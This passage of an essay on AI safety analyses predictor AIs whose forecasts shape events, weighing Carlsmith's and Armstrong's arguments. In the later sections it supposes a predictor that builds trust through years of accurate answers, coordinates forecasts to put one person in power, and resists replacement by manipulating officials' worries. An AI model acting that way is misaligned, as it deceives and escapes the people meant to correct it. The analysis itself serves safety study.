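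Some harms are also complete before anyone can correct them. A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent. A bank run may last a few days, which gives a central bank time to lend the bank money. The harm from a hospital model that withholds a useful treatment may be spread over years, so people can still save most of its future patients if they find out. Carlsmith's reply is weak in the missile case, stronger for the bank run, and stronger still for the hospital model if somebody discovers the problem.

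Checking forecasts against events may not lead to that discovery. When the owner in Armstrong's example closes the company, the profit really is zero, and the AI appears to have foreseen a problem that never existed. If war followed a 90% forecast of war, the forecaster would also look accurate, just as the radiotherapy model's score rose when it harmed patients. Governments would probably trust the next forecast more. People who often miss errors in the advice they read are even less likely to question advice that came true.

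People can contain a harm without knowing its cause. Governments would try to end a war whether or not they blamed the forecaster, but they would need to know what caused it to prevent the next one. The forecaster's good record therefore weakens Carlsmith's reply most when the same harm can happen many times, and the speed of the harm weakens it most when a single occurrence would be catastrophic.

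His reply seems right about permanent human disempowerment, which would probably take many steps and give people many chances to interfere. It is less convincing about a single nuclear war or a worldwide financial collapse. Many people would call either a catastrophe even if humanity recovered, and neither requires a forecaster that resists being switched off.

### A predictor that does select for consequences

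If a predictor chose its answers for their effects and had aims that extended beyond each question, it would have a reason to earn people's trust, for example by answering harmless questions accurately for years. It could also search for unusual predictions with large effects, such as Armstrong's coded profit figure, rather than rely on an ordinary forecast happening to be dangerous.

Selecting predictions for their effects matters most when a disaster requires several of them to fit together. Suppose that someone could seize power only if twenty forecasts all came out a certain way, and that each question had three accurate answers, one of which helped. A predictor that picked among them at random would give all twenty helpful answers about once in 3.5 billion attempts, whereas one with the goal of putting that person in power would give them every time. Errors that share a cause could raise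 the chance of this happening without a goal, but a shared tendency towards alarm would probably spread general panic rather than put one particular person in charge.

Such a predictor would also be much harder to correct. If a government planned to replace it, the predictor could forecast that the replacement would fail, or choose answers that kept officials too worried to switch it off. Carlsmith's comparison with nuclear contamination would no longer apply.

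A predictor that chose its forecasts for their consequences but treated every question separately would be less dangerous. It might announce whichever probability of war gave it the best score, but it would have no incentive to avoid being switched off the next day. In the original war example, it would be safer than a predictor that left the answer to chance, because the best-scoring forecast kept the peace.
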